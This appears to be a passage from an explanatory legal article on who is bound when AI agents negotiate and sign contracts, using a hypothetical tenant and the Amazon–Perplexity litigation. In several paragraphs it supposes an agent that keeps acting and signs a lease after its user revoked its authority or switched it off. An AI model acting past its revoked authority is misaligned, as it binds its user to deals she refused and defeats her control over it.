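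In the second version, Ana has good reason to keep her €1,400 limit secret, but a landlord who doesn't know it can reasonably believe that her agent may agree to more. She can solve this by telling him that the agent may discuss terms but only she can sign. That reveals the limit of the agent's authority without revealing what she would pay. A signed mandate could prove that she told him this, as long as he receives it before the deal.

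Revocation has the same problem. When Ana tells a human agent to stop, his actual authority ends, but his apparent authority lasts until the landlord can no longer reasonably believe in it. Under Article 2005 of the French Civil Code, a principal who notifies only her representative can't use the revocation against third parties who dealt with him without knowing about it. She can claim compensation from the representative, but that doesn't help her if the representative is a program.

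Ana might argue that she was no longer "using" the AI agent when it signed, particularly if she had switched it off and the provider's servers kept it running. UNCITRAL's guide lists control as one factor, which would support her. The landlord would reply that he had no way of knowing. A court might find his reply more convincing if Ana could easily have told him, and less so if his own system could have checked whether her authorisation was still valid. No established rule requires him to make that check.

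Ana should therefore write to everyone her agent has dealt with as soon as she revokes its authority. If the message reaches the landlord at 12:05 and the agent signs at 13:00, he can't reasonably claim he still believed the agent had her authority. An expiry date in a mandate that the landlord has seen gives her similar protection, even if she forgets to write. If she discovers an unauthorised lease, she should object before she moves in or pays anything, since either could amount to ratification.

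### Where the law requires a human

None of these rules requires a person to approve the lease. EU law does require human involvement in some automated decisions, mainly to protect the people those decisions affect.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. So if a letting company's software rejects Ana by itself, she may be able to demand that someone look at her application. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating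 a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The article doesn't require Ana's own agent to consult her, and it doesn't invalidate a lease just because two programs agreed on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the kind of control Ana wants. It requires providers to design systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and it mentions automation bias. But it applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and some that make decisions about workers, so it could cover a letting company's credit checks or an employer's pay-setting agent. An agent that looks for a flat for Ana isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The EU has also postponed the duties for the listed uses until December 2027.

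Consumers can sometimes cancel a deal regardless of who made it. EU consumers can cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent made a mistake. If the seller failed to tell the consumer about this right, the period grows by up to 12 months. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites or apps. But the right doesn't cover home rentals. It also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and event tickets for a particular date, which are typical bookings for an agent to make. The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase.

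These rights were written for people who read websites. If a seller shows the cancellation terms only to Ana's agent, it is debatable whether the seller has informed Ana. A seller that wants to be safe should also send the terms to her.

### Can a platform refuse an agent its user has authorised?

Even if Ana's authority is valid, a website may refuse to deal with her agent. The leading case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

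In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban before trial. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission and that the customers' permission wasn't enough. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. It reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The technical design mattered because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant sent them screenshots from the customer's computer, and they sent back instructions. Cooley notes that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection.

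The court therefore didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the district judge had distinguished the two kinds of permission, while the appeals court decided the case on who had accessed the computers. The appeals court also left other legal claims open. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling as a narrow improvement on a bad precedent. Commenting on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. He asks where this leaves customers, since they could also be liable for acts treated as their own.

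On 10 September, the appeals court refused another request from Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent Muse, telling customers that an unauthorised AI agent had violated conditions they had accepted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use such details without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

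At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the appeals court's reasoning because employees are people. On 1 December, the judge removed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

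For now, a customer's permission can help protect the maker of her agent from a claim under US anti-hacking law, but it doesn't oblige the platform to let the agent in. If a rental platform blocked Ana's agent in the middle of a negotiation, she would have to finish negotiating herself, and she might lose her account if she tried to get around the block.

### Are new rules needed?

UNCITRAL mostly relies on existing law, assuming in its guide that courts can deal with unexpected results under rules they already have, such as those on mistake. Article 8 is optional because of concerns during drafting that a special rule might interfere with established principles of national law. Separate rules for automated contracts could also lead to disputes about when they apply. If an agent negotiates a lease and Ana glances at it before approving, the two sides could spend months arguing over whether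 the deal was automated.

The case for new rules is strongest for consumers. A company can test its agent, insure against mistakes and negotiate with the provider over who pays for them. A consumer like Ana usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate her for an overpriced lease.

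Agreements between the parties could fill some gaps. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for deals between businesses, which the institute has not yet approved.

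Contract terms are a weaker solution for Ana, because she rarely gets to write them. The protection in UNCITRAL's article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a rental platform could include a term that makes tenants responsible for everything their agents do. Laws against unfair consumer terms might invalidate that term, but Ana would have to go to court to find out.

Existing law seems adequate for deciding whether two agents have made a contract. It works less well when an agent keeps acting after its user has dismissed it, because the user has to warn people she may never have heard of. A new rule could require the agent's provider, which often knows whom the agent has contacted, to warn them as soon as the user revokes the agent's authority. Legislators would still have to decide who bears the loss if, for example, a landlord signs a lease a minute before the warning arrives.
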